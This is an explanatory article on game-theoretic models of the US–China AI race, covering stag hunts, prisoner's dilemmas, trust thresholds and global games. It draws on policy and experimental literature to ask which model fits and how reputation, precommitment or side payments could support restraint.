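# How states can move from unilateral AI development to coordinated agreements: reputation, communication, precommitment and side payments

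## What is a coordination game with a safe but inferior equilibrium?

In a coordination game, each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one pattern of choices is stable. In one type, called a stag hunt or assurance game, one stable pattern is better for everyone but brings a heavy loss to anyone who tries it alone, while another is worse for everyone but carries little risk. The game is a simple model of how two states could both prefer joint limits on artificial intelligence (AI) development to a race, yet race anyway. Doubt on each side about whether the other will hold back is enough to cause this, even if neither state is hostile. Whether the rival AI powers actually have these preferences is a separate question.

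### The stag hunt

In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined a group of early humans hunting a deer. Each man understands that he must stay at his post. But if a hare runs past, he chases it, and once he has caught it he "would have cared very little about having caused his companions to lose theirs", as translated in the John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag*.

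Rousseau did not say how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, so we can't tell from the passage which game the men are playing. His hunter leaves because he gives no thought to tomorrow, whereas the hunter in the modern version leaves because he is unsure of his companions. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave payoffs for two hunters. A hare is worth 3 to the man who hunts it, whatever the other man does. A share of the stag is worth 4, but catching it takes both men, and a man who hunts it alone gets 0.

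This is a game in the technical sense, which Crawford (2013), in *Lecture Slides*, defines as a decision situation with several people, where each person's outcome depends on the others' decisions as well as his own. The central concept for analysing it is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only his own. Both men hunting the stag is an equilibrium, because a man who switched to hares would drop from 4 to 3. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, because a man who switched to the stag would drop from 3 to 0. One man hunting each is not an equilibrium, because either would gain by joining the other.

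John Nash proved in 1950 and 1951 that every game with finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium. Some games have more than one, including the stag hunt, which has a good one and a bad one. The stag hunt also belongs to the large class of games in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. According to the background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) turned attention to that class and away from games like chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

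### The standard example

In the AI version of the game, two states replace the hunters. Each can Restrain (keep to joint limits on AI development) or Race (develop without them). Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff, and the second is State B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

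The payoffs come from an example in Robert Aumann's chapter *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), but the story about AI is not his. The units are arbitrary, so multiplying every payoff by ten would change nothing.

There are again two equilibria in which each state makes a definite choice. In the coordinated equilibrium both restrain, and a state that broke away would fall from 9 to 8. In the unilateral equilibrium both race, and a state that stopped on its own would fall from 7 to 0. Racing is the safe action, in the sense that its payoff hardly depends on the other side: a racing state gets 7 or 8, a restraining state 9 or 0. (The word "safe" describes the payoff and implies nothing about the AI that comes out of the race.)

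Skyrms's hare hunter always gets 3, whereas a racing state gets one point more if its rival restrains. Skyrms counts both versions as stag hunts, since the tension between mutual benefit and individual risk is the same. Because of the extra point, each state wants the other to restrain regardless of its own plans, so it has a motive to promise restraint even when it intends to race. This motive is central to Aumann's chapter.

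### How much trust restraint requires

A state that is certain of its rival's restraint should restrain, and a state that is certain of a race should race. Between these lies a probability at which the two actions are equally good. To find it in general, write the four payoffs as letters, as Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, do:

- R is the payoff to each state when both restrain (9).
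- T is the payoff to a state that races while the other restrains (8).
- P is the payoff to each state when both race (7).
- S is the payoff to a state that restrains while the other races (0).

The game is a stag hunt when R is greater than T, R is greater than P, and P is greater than S. Let p be the probability, in one state's judgement, that the other will restrain. Then restraint yields pR + (1−p)S on average, and racing yields pT + (1−p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

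p(R−T) ≥ (1−p)(P−S).

On the left is what a state gains by joining a restrained rival instead of exploiting it, weighted by the chance that the rival restrains. On the right is what it loses by restraining alone, weighted by the chance that the rival races. Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

p* = (P−S) / ((R−T) + (P−S)).

In the standard example, this threshold is (7−0) / ((9−8) + (7−0)) = 7/8. A state that sees an 80% chance that its rival will show restraint expects a payoff of 7.2 from restraint and 7.8 from racing, so it races even though it thinks its rival will probably hold back. At 90%, it expects 8.1 from restraint and 7.9 from racing, so it chooses restraint.

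Economists often report one minus the trust threshold, here 1/8, instead of the threshold itself. Dal Bó and colleagues use this number to measure the "basin of attraction" of the cooperative action. It is the highest probability of the other player choosing the safe action at which cooperation is still the best reply. The game also has a third equilibrium, in which each state restrains with probability exactly 7/8, leaving the other indifferent between its two actions. This equilibrium is a poor prediction because any small shift in belief moves both states towards one of the other two.

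The threshold depends on how the 1 point that a state gives up by exploiting a restrained rival compares with the 7 points that it loses by being the only one to restrain. The formula does not directly include the gap between 9 and 7, which is the whole benefit of moving from a race to mutual restraint. Changing one payoff at a time shows how far the threshold can move.

| Game | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
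|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's two hunters | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Standard example | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7/8 |
| Lone restrainer gets 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2/3 |
| A race is worth only 1 to each side | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Lone racer gets 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 0 | none |

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had experimental subjects play the standard example and the game in the row with a payoff of 5, with that row's payoffs divided by ten. A third version gives the lone cooperator the equivalent of 1. Its threshold is 6/7 by the formula, but Charness's footnote gives 5/6.

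### Two ways of being the better equilibrium

In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two properties that can favor different equilibria in such a game. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player does better in it than in any other equilibrium. Mutual restraint is payoff-dominant here because it gives each player 9, while mutual racing gives 7. In a symmetric two-player game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best reply for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. At even odds, restraint has an expected payoff of 4.5 and racing 7.5, so mutual racing is risk-dominant. A quicker test is whether the threshold is above one half, which makes the safe equilibrium risk-dominant, or below it, which makes the cooperative one risk-dominant.

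Harsanyi and Selten at first held that payoff dominance should guide rational players ahead of risk dominance, as Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) recount in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*. The intuition is that both players can see which equilibrium they would agree on if they could talk, and can choose it without talking. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995, partly because of Aumann's chapter, and kept only risk dominance.

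A bet in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) shows why someone might choose the safe but inferior option. If you accept the bet, you win $10,000 when a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 when the stranger declines. You both do best if you both accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90% sure that the stranger will too. Van Damme and Carlsson suspected that many people would hesitate even after a conversation.

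They also showed more formally how a small doubt can spread. Suppose two hunters each estimate, with a slight error, how many hares are about. A hunter who sees so many that hunting hares beats a share of the stag will leave whatever his companion does. A hunter who sees slightly fewer would rather stay if his companion did, but his companion's estimate may be high enough that he is certain to leave, so the first hunter leaves too. The same reasoning then applies to a hunter who sees fewer still. It stops only where hunting hares is worth half a share of the stag, which is exactly the boundary given by risk dominance. This holds however small the errors are.

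The argument depends on both hunters estimating the same quantity. If each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare too valuable to pass up, the joint hunt remains an equilibrium even when ordinary hares are quite valuable. For states, this suggests that shared uncertainty about the gains from racing may harm coordination more than a small, separate risk that either government defects for its own reasons.

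Neither criterion is a law of behaviour, and laboratory subjects left without any help often, though not always, end up in the safe equilibrium.

### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

Changing one payoff in the standard example, so that a state racing alone gets 10 instead of 8, turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, the more famous model of failed cooperation. If its rival restrains, a state now gets 10 from racing and 9 from restraint. If its rival races, it still gets 7 from racing and 0 from restraint. Racing is better in both cases, so no belief about the rival can make restraint worthwhile. The formula accordingly gives 7/6, which cannot be a probability. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though both states would still prefer mutual restraint, which gives them 9 each instead of 7.

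The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, a state that is confident enough of its rival's restraint will show restraint too, out of self-interest, so an agreement that both states believe in needs no enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, a remedy has to change the payoffs. Perfect confidence would if anything make matters worse, because a state that is sure of its rival's restraint can get a payoff of 10 by defecting.

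Repetition can change the payoffs. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. After each round there is a 60% chance of another. Players can either always defect or cooperate until the other defects, then defect from then on. Over the expected length of the game, two conditional cooperators get 7.5 each and two constant defectors get 5 each. When the two strategies meet, the defector gets 7 and the conditional cooperator 4. These are stag hunt payoffs, with a trust threshold of 2/3. If the chance of another round were below 50%, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma. The prospect of future dealings therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, but it can make cooperating the better choice for players who trust each other enough, whereas in a single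 round defecting is better however much they trust each other.

### More than two states

Now suppose there are n states, and restraint works only if all of them restrain. A state that restrains gets 9 if all the others do and 0 otherwise. A state that races gets 8 if all the others restrain and 7 otherwise. The calculation is the same as before, except that p is now the probability that all the others restrain, and it must still be at least 7/8.

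If the others decide independently, and each restrains with probability q, the condition becomes q^(n−1) ≥ 7/8. This requires q to be at least 87.5% with two states, about 93.5% with three, about 97% with five, and about 98.5% with ten. If q stays at 87.5% with five states, the chance that all four others restrain is only about 59%, and a state's expected payoff is roughly 5.3 from restraint and 7.6 from racing.

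In an eighteenth-century passage that Skyrms quotes, David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each can easily know the other's mind, but that a thousand people can hardly agree to do the same.

This assumes that states decide independently, but states watch one another. If the other four would either all restrain or all refuse, the fifth needs only 87.5% confidence in the group. Correlation does not help when states share the same doubt. In van Damme and Carlsson's model, where hunters' estimates are slightly mistaken, a hunt that needs all five hunters breaks down once a hare is worth more than a fifth of one hunter's share of the stag, compared with half for a two-hunter hunt. States would also need less confidence in one another if an agreement could tolerate a few states staying out.

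### What could move players from one equilibrium to the other

When two states are already racing, each correctly believes that the other will race, and racing is its best response. Skyrms points out that standard game theory takes beliefs as given, so it does little to explain how these beliefs might change.

Models in which players adapt over time give hardly more reason to expect cooperation. When nearly everyone hunts hares, hunting hares has the highest payoff, so players who switch to the strategy with the highest payoff return to hares. Random mistakes can shift the population in either direction, but when mistakes are rare, it spends almost all its time hunting hares.

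Skyrms finds some exceptions. If one central player interacts with everyone and rarely revises his choice, everyone else will probably follow his switch to hunting stag within two rounds, although a switch back to hares spreads just as fast. If players can learn whom to interact with, stag hunters find one another and prosper, and others may then imitate them. This second route is of limited use to two leading AI powers, because neither can replace the other with a more reliable rival.

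The remaining option is to add a device to the game, meaning something that alters beliefs, moves or payoffs. Communication works on beliefs. Each state tells the other what it intends, hoping to raise the other's estimate above the threshold. Reputation also works on beliefs, using a record of kept or broken agreements as evidence. Precommitment changes the order of moves or the available choices, because one state takes a visible step that is costly or impossible to reverse before the other has to decide. Side payments change the payoffs, for instance by compensating a state that restrains alone. In the standard example, raising that state's payoff from 0 to 5 would lower the threshold from 7/8 to 2/3.

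## Are rival AI powers playing such a game?

Whether the United States and China are in a stag hunt depends on how likely each government thinks a race is to end in disaster and how much it thinks a state gains by getting ahead. The game can be a stag hunt if each expects racing alone to do it more harm than good, but it is more likely a prisoner's dilemma if each expects to benefit from racing alone.

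### Weighing danger against advantage

Let joint restraint be worth 0 to each state. A state that races alone gains a, and the state it leaves behind loses l. Racing also risks a disaster, such as a war or the loss of control over an AI system, in which both states lose D no matter who causes it. The probability of disaster is c if one state races and c′ if both do. Assume for now that two racing states stay level, so neither gains a or loses l.

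| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −l − cD, a − cD |
| **A races** | a − cD, −l − cD | −c′D, −c′D |

If B restrains, A gets 0 from restraint and a − cD from racing, so restraint is better when the expected damage from a disaster exceeds the prize (cD > a). If B races, A gets −l − cD from restraint and −c′D from racing, so racing is better when the loss from falling behind exceeds the extra expected damage from a second racer (l > (c′−c)D). The game is a stag hunt when both conditions hold. Each of the other three combinations gives a different game.

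| | l > (c′−c)D | l < (c′−c)D |
|---|---|---|
| **cD > a** | Stag hunt | Harmony: restraint is better whatever the other does |
| **cD < a** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken: each wants to race if the other restrains, and to restrain if the other races |

Both states prefer joint restraint to a joint race in all four games, but only because the model gives a joint race no benefits. If a joint race brought each state medical or economic gains worth more than c′D, both would prefer it to joint restraint. Game theorists call this case deadlock, and an agreement on restraint could not make both states better off.

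Suppose D = 100, a = 3 and l = 20, and the chance of disaster is 5% with one racer and 10% with two. The expected damage from a lone racer, cD, is then 5, which is more than the prize of 3. A second racer adds another 5, which is less than the 20 lost by falling behind, so the game is a stag hunt. In the earlier notation, R is 0, T is −2, P is −10 and S is −25, so the trust threshold is 15/17, or about 0.88, close to the 7/8 of the standard example. If the probabilities are only 2% and 4%, a lone racer expects 3 − 2 = 1, which is more than the 0 from joint restraint. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which a joint race leaves each state at −4.

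When two racers are exactly twice as dangerous as one, the threshold simplifies to (l − cD)/(l − a). If a, l and D are held fixed, the threshold falls quickly as the danger grows.

| Chance of disaster with one racer | With two | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 5% | 10% | Stag hunt | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | Stag hunt | 0.59 |
| 15% | 30% | Stag hunt | 0.29 |
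| 25% | 50% | Harmony | not needed |

Unlike the prize, the loss from being left behind (l) can't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because it does not appear in the condition cD > a. But at a 5% danger, raising l from 20 to 100 increases the threshold for restraint from 0.88 to 0.98. A state that dreads falling behind may sincerely prefer joint restraint and still hold back only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too.

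More powerful AI would plausibly increase a, l and D in proportion, since it would be a bigger prize, a bigger threat in a rival's hands and a bigger danger if it got out of control. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor doesn't change the states' incentives, so learning that AI will be more powerful than expected gives them no added reason for either restraint or racing, unless it also changes the probability of disaster.

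The threshold also depends on the assumption that racing states stay level. If a race must have a winner and each state has an even chance, joint racing lowers each state's average payoff by a further 8.5 in the 5% example. The threshold then drops to about 0.76, because racing offers less protection against being left behind.

Both states also have to see the danger. Suppose State A puts the chance of disaster from one racer at 5% and State B puts it at 2%. B will race whatever A does, and A will race too if it knows this. If A does not know what B believes, it has to estimate the chance that B is an assurance type, a state that would restrain itself if it were confident that the other would. If A needs that chance to be at least 15/17 before it restrains itself, a 12% chance that B is not an assurance type is enough to make A race.

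### The argument that it is a stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two premises held by people who want the United States to race. The first is that artificial superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these same premises make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

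One risk is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its power to retaliate has a motive to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. Another is loss of control. The AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, since otherwise rivals could keep up, and such fast improvement leaves little time to work out how to control it. The last risk is the concentration of power at home, because the few people in charge of such a system could override democratic checks. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

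The argument makes a large D plausible and gives reasons why c and a would rise together. It does not show that cD exceeds a, because Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. The danger to liberal democracy would also matter more to the US government than to the Chinese government.

Their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" is harder to accept. They reason that states need less trust as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens, but the trust needed also depends on l. Their premises make l enormous, because they count being at a rival's mercy as a worst case on a par with human extinction. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Since the two outcomes are equally bad, the United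 States builds. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

Their payoff table for the trust dilemma gives a very different threshold. The table appears to swap the payoffs of the lone cooperator and the lone defector, because as written, cooperation is better whatever the other state does. With those payoffs swapped back, the threshold is only 1/9.

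A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Its main variable is the probability that the winner of the race loses control of the AI, which would be equally bad for everyone. Racing alone becomes worse than joint restraint once this probability exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from losing control. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%.

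The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear-style deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good. Ash also argued that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a dangerous AI is the same act as "firing" it, so a state that held back could not retaliate. This argument concerns how bad it is to lose, which, as the post correctly observes, does not affect the crossover.

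The trust threshold does depend on how bad losing is, however. Suppose, in the post's model, that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20% chance of happening. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state needs to be 44% confident that its rival will cooperate. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% confident. Ash's worry therefore makes cooperation harder to achieve, but the race is still a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

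### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called an international safety treaty "fanciful" in a 2024 essay that the post quotes at length. He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a lag of months could become permanent, and that any arms control would be "extremely unstable" because breaking out of it is so tempting. He does not distinguish between two reasons for breaking out, which the model treats separately. If states are tempted to win the prize, a is larger than cD and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If they fear that the other side will break out first, the game may be a stag hunt with a threshold close to 1. Both motives would lead to a race, but evidence of the rival's restraint could stop it only in the stag hunt.

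The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that rival powers developing AGI are in a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do.) Overfishing also starts out as a prisoner's dilemma, but it becomes a stag hunt over time because cheats catch less as fish stocks shrink, and because fishing nations meet again every year and can punish one another. According to the post, AGI has none of these features, since its capabilities do not run out with use, the winner may lock in its lead in a single round, and a rival's safety lapses are largely invisible.

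Yet the post also concedes that a racer gets the prize only if it keeps control of the AI. If racers are likely to lose control, the game becomes more like a stag hunt, and evidence of such failures could lead governments to see it that way. This is close to the position of the post it seems to contradict. The two posts disagree more about the probability of disaster, or about what governments believe that probability to be, than about the logic.

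A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that winning could be worth much more to an individual leader than a calculation about national power implies, because fast progress might let that leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author doubted that government decision-makers think this way.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the research organisation RAND, does not decide between the two games, despite its title. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country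 imposes a shared cost on both.

The advantage gained by accelerating alone is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If it exceeds the shared cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. The advantage is then 0.3 × 60 = 18, so a shared cost of 10 gives a prisoner's dilemma and one of 25 gives a stag hunt. Applying the general formula to their payoffs gives a trust threshold equal to the advantage divided by the shared cost, which is 18/25, or 72%, in the stag hunt example. Restraint becomes the risk-dominant choice once the shared cost is more than twice the advantage.

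In this model, a second accelerating country adds no danger, so games of chicken and harmony cannot arise as long as being first is worth more than being second. The model also assumes that one of the two countries will build AGI, so "restraint" means developing it more slowly and carefully rather than abstaining.

Governments also have less reason to hold back if they expect AGI very soon. This can be seen in a version of the prisoner's dilemma above, with an advantage of 18 and a cost of 10, that runs for many rounds. Each country fixes its pace at the outset, and both earn interim returns until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, joint restraint is stable only if a country's interim return from the baseline pace exceeds its return from accelerating alone by more than 8 per round. If the chance is 10%, a difference of about 0.9 is enough.

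*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, presents a race model that adds hostility between states. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and each must choose whether to deploy it now or wait until it is better understood. The winner gets 0, both states lose 1 in a disaster, and the loser of the race loses an amount between 0 and 1, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. Higher enmity never reduces the risk of disaster and often raises it. A state that is behind but still has a chance can be the most reckless if it hates losing enough. Stag-hunt behaviour appears in a middle range of incentives, where each state avoids riskier versions of the technology only if it expects the other to do the same.

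In the same model, safety research can backfire. In one low-enmity example, both states deploy the most powerful version available if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both wait until the laggard catches up and then deploy a safer version. Safety research can also backfire in the first model in this section, where lowering the risk of disaster from each racer from 5% to 2% turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that had been holding back would start to race, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 4%. If they were already racing, it would fall from 10% to 4%.

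Some security scholars dispute the inputs to all these models. In a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not reliably disarm a nuclear rival, which can use decoys, isolate its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, both the prize for winning the race and the loss from losing it are smaller than Aschenbrenner supposes. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Joint restraint in the model would then carry its own danger. Miles Brundage takes the opposite view, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety.

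### What Washington and Beijing believe

Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. The public evidence of what they believe is indirect.

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. That December, Katzke and Futerman judged that this idea had not yet had much influence on policy, and that the dominant aim was still a general technological lead over China. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. This evidence doesn't settle which game Washington thinks it is playing, because a government can want better chips, better companies and wider use of AI than its rival and still prefer that neither side build the most dangerous systems.

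*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, but adds that outsiders can hardly tell how much weight to give this. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models first. If so, China would lose relatively little by coming second, which favours coordination. But that reasoning applies to AI as an ordinary economic technology. If Beijing came to believe that an American system could neutralise its nuclear deterrent, as Katzke and Futerman suppose, it would find coming second intolerable.

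Statements of this kind are weak evidence. A government wants its rival to show restraint in either game, so it has a reason to stress the dangers of AI whatever it privately believes. Conduct is also weak evidence, because a state that prefers joint restraint but distrusts its rival races just as a state that would race whatever its rival did. The two would act differently if they had good evidence that the other side was holding back, but neither government has had such evidence about the most advanced systems.

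The forum post relies instead on the heads of AI companies, several of whom say they take the danger seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the probability of doom at 10% or more. At 10%, the post's model gives a stag hunt if doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But governments would have to make and keep an agreement, and their estimates may be quite different.

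### What if nobody knows where the danger begins?

The models so far treat racing as a yes-or-no choice with a known risk. But a state could go slightly beyond an agreed limit, and nobody knows how far AI can advance before a disaster becomes likely. Economists have studied a comparable problem in climate policy, where countries fear crossing a threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic.

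If countries know the threshold for catastrophe, each one's contribution can decide whether they avoid it. As Barrett puts it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." In an invented example, ten countries must together cut emissions by 100 units, or each will lose 20. Each unit costs the country that cuts it 1. If every country cuts 10, one that cuts a unit less saves 1 but loses 20, so nobody wants to cheat. If no other country cuts anything, a country would have to spend 100 to avoid losing 20, so it cuts nothing either. Like the stag hunt, the game has a good equilibrium and a bad one.

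Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Within that range, cutting one unit less raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. A country that does so saves 1 and has an expected loss of only 0.2, so it cheats. The ten countries together lose 2 for each uncut unit, so they would still be better off if everyone cut. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, an agreement can again be self-enforcing if the countries narrow the range to less than 20 units.

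Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this reasoning in the laboratory. In experiments of this type, players decide how much of their own money to put towards hypothetical emission cuts, and everyone in the group loses heavily if the total falls short. Barrett and Dannenberg found that fear of a known threshold could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game and make successful collective action "virtually assured", even when the size of the loss was uncertain. But when the location of the threshold is uncertain, coordination collapses and catastrophe becomes all but guaranteed, according to a summary of this and later experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

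In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg report a later experiment that looked for the level of uncertainty at which cooperation starts to fail. Their theory predicted that cooperation should succeed when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fail when it is large, with a sharp change in between. The players' behaviour strongly supported the prediction. According to the same summary of the literature, an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold. Other experiments found cooperation especially poor when players did not even know the odds of the possible thresholds.

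That last condition resembles AI most closely. Governments can disagree about how bad a disaster would be, as long as they agree that it would be bad enough. But if they can't say roughly which systems would be dangerous, each can reason that one more step adds little risk and brings a real advantage. Research that showed more precisely which systems would be dangerous could therefore help governments coordinate, even if it didn't reduce the danger.

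The comparison has limits. The laboratory players knew that a threshold existed and what range it fell in, and they lost modest sums if they failed. AI may have no single threshold, and governments deciding about their security may behave differently from people spending an experimenter's money.

### What the states could agree on

"Restraint" can mean many agreements, which differ in how much a state gains by cheating and how much it loses by complying alone. The same two states could therefore be in a stag hunt over one agreement and a prisoner's dilemma over another.

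States risk little by agreeing to notify each other of serious AI incidents. A state that reports while its rival stays silent suffers some embarrassment and may reveal something about its systems, but it does not fall behind in development. Even so, a state might prefer to read its rival's reports and send none, which would make the agreement a prisoner's dilemma with low stakes. The agreement could also do little to reduce the danger of a race.

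Common safety rules go further. The two sides would keep developing AI but accept the same tests and precautions, much like the baseline pace in the RAND model. A side that complied alone would lose the time that the precautions take. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that conventional arms control can work for AI, because military and civilian uses are so alike that inspectors would have to see too much. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems recognisable.

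Limits on training or deployment address the most dangerous systems directly, but they also expose a state that complies alone to the largest loss. A limit on deployment alone lets each side build a system and keep it in reserve, so a cheater could deploy it quickly. It also doesn't prevent accidents during development. A limit on training leaves a cheater with more work to do before it gains an advantage. Katzke and Futerman favour a treaty covering only superintelligence projects, which they expect to be easier to distinguish from civilian work than AI in general. They would leave other military uses, such as autonomous drones, to separate agreements.

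States could also trade restraint for other benefits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

The most ambitious option is for the rivals to build an advanced system together. Neither would fall behind the other, at least in principle, and both could enjoy benefits they would give up under a ban. But they would have to settle who controls the system and how to divide what it produces. Suppose one plan gives the United States 60% of the benefits and China 40%, and another plan reverses the shares. Both governments may prefer either plan to a race, yet keep racing while each holds out for the larger share.

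## What do players do when they have no device?

Without a device, two states in the standard example would probably end up racing. In data that Dal Bó and colleagues collected from earlier experiments, 52% of the 40 subjects in a game with the same trust threshold, 7/8, began by cooperating, but none did by the eighth round. In other games of this type, two players often reach the better equilibrium without help if the threshold is lower or if they keep the same partner.

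### The case for the better equilibrium

Game theorists have several tests for discarding implausible equilibria, but most of them can't decide between the equilibria here. One test is whether an equilibrium survives a small chance that the other player makes a mistake. Both equilibria of the standard example pass, because a state that is 99% sure its rival will show restraint, or 99% sure it will race, still does the same. Crawford (1991) points out in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that the notable exception is Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory, which puts payoff dominance first.

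Their idea, that players can pick the equilibrium they would have agreed on, looks especially strong in the standard example. Mutual restraint gives both states their highest payoff in the table, so the states have nothing to bargain over.

Crawford explains that to choose the better equilibrium, a player must see that it is the obvious choice and also think it so obvious that the others will probably expect everyone to see it. With a threshold of 7/8, a modest doubt about any of this is enough to make a state race.

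Payoff dominance also does not account for how much a player loses by cooperating alone. Dal Bó and colleagues give two games in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual safe play is worth 0, so payoff dominance selects cooperation in both. But a lone cooperator loses 1 in the first game and 100 in the second, which puts the trust thresholds at 1/3 and about 98%.

### How a small private doubt spreads

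The two hunters with slightly mistaken estimates of the hares illustrate a general result that Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved for two-player, two-action games in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*.

To see each step for two states, let v be the payoff to each when both race, and v + 1 the payoff to a state that races alone. Restraint still brings 9 if the other state also holds back and 0 if it races, so the trust threshold is v/8. The standard example has v = 7.

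Now suppose neither government knows v. Each makes its own estimate, which may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Before making its estimate, each thinks v could lie anywhere in a wide range that includes values below 0 and above 8.

1. A state that estimates v at more than 8 races whatever it expects of its rival, because racing alone would bring it more than the 9 from mutual restraint.
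2. A state with an estimate just below 8 would restrain only if it were almost certain that its rival would too. But the rival's estimate is about as likely to be above 8 as below it, and above 8 the rival is certain to race. So this state races as well. With errors of this size, the same reasoning rules out restraint for every estimate above 7.84.
3. Each state can work out that the other will race above 7.84. A state with an estimate just under 7.84 is therefore in the position that a state just under 8 was in before, and it races too.
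4. The boundary keeps moving down. A state right at the boundary sees at most an even chance that its rival will restrain, and it needs a chance of v/8. The process stops only where v/8 equals one half, at v = 4.

The argument also works from the other end. A state that estimates v at less than 0 restrains whatever its rival does. A state with a slightly higher estimate therefore thinks its rival is likely enough to restrain that it restrains too, and the same reasoning applies to higher and higher estimates up to 4. The only remaining pattern of play is that a state races if its estimate is above 4 and restrains if it is below. At v = 7, both states race, in line with risk dominance.

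The result is strange because a state with an estimate of 7 is sure that v is at most 7.1, and therefore that both sides would be better off under mutual restraint. It also knows that its rival's estimate is at most 7.2, so the rival must also be sure that mutual restraint is better for both. But if the rival's estimate is 7.2, it can't rule out that the first state's is 7.4. Each further step of reasoning about what the other side believes adds another 0.2, and the fifth step reaches 8, where a race is certain. With smaller errors, the chain takes more steps but still reaches 8.

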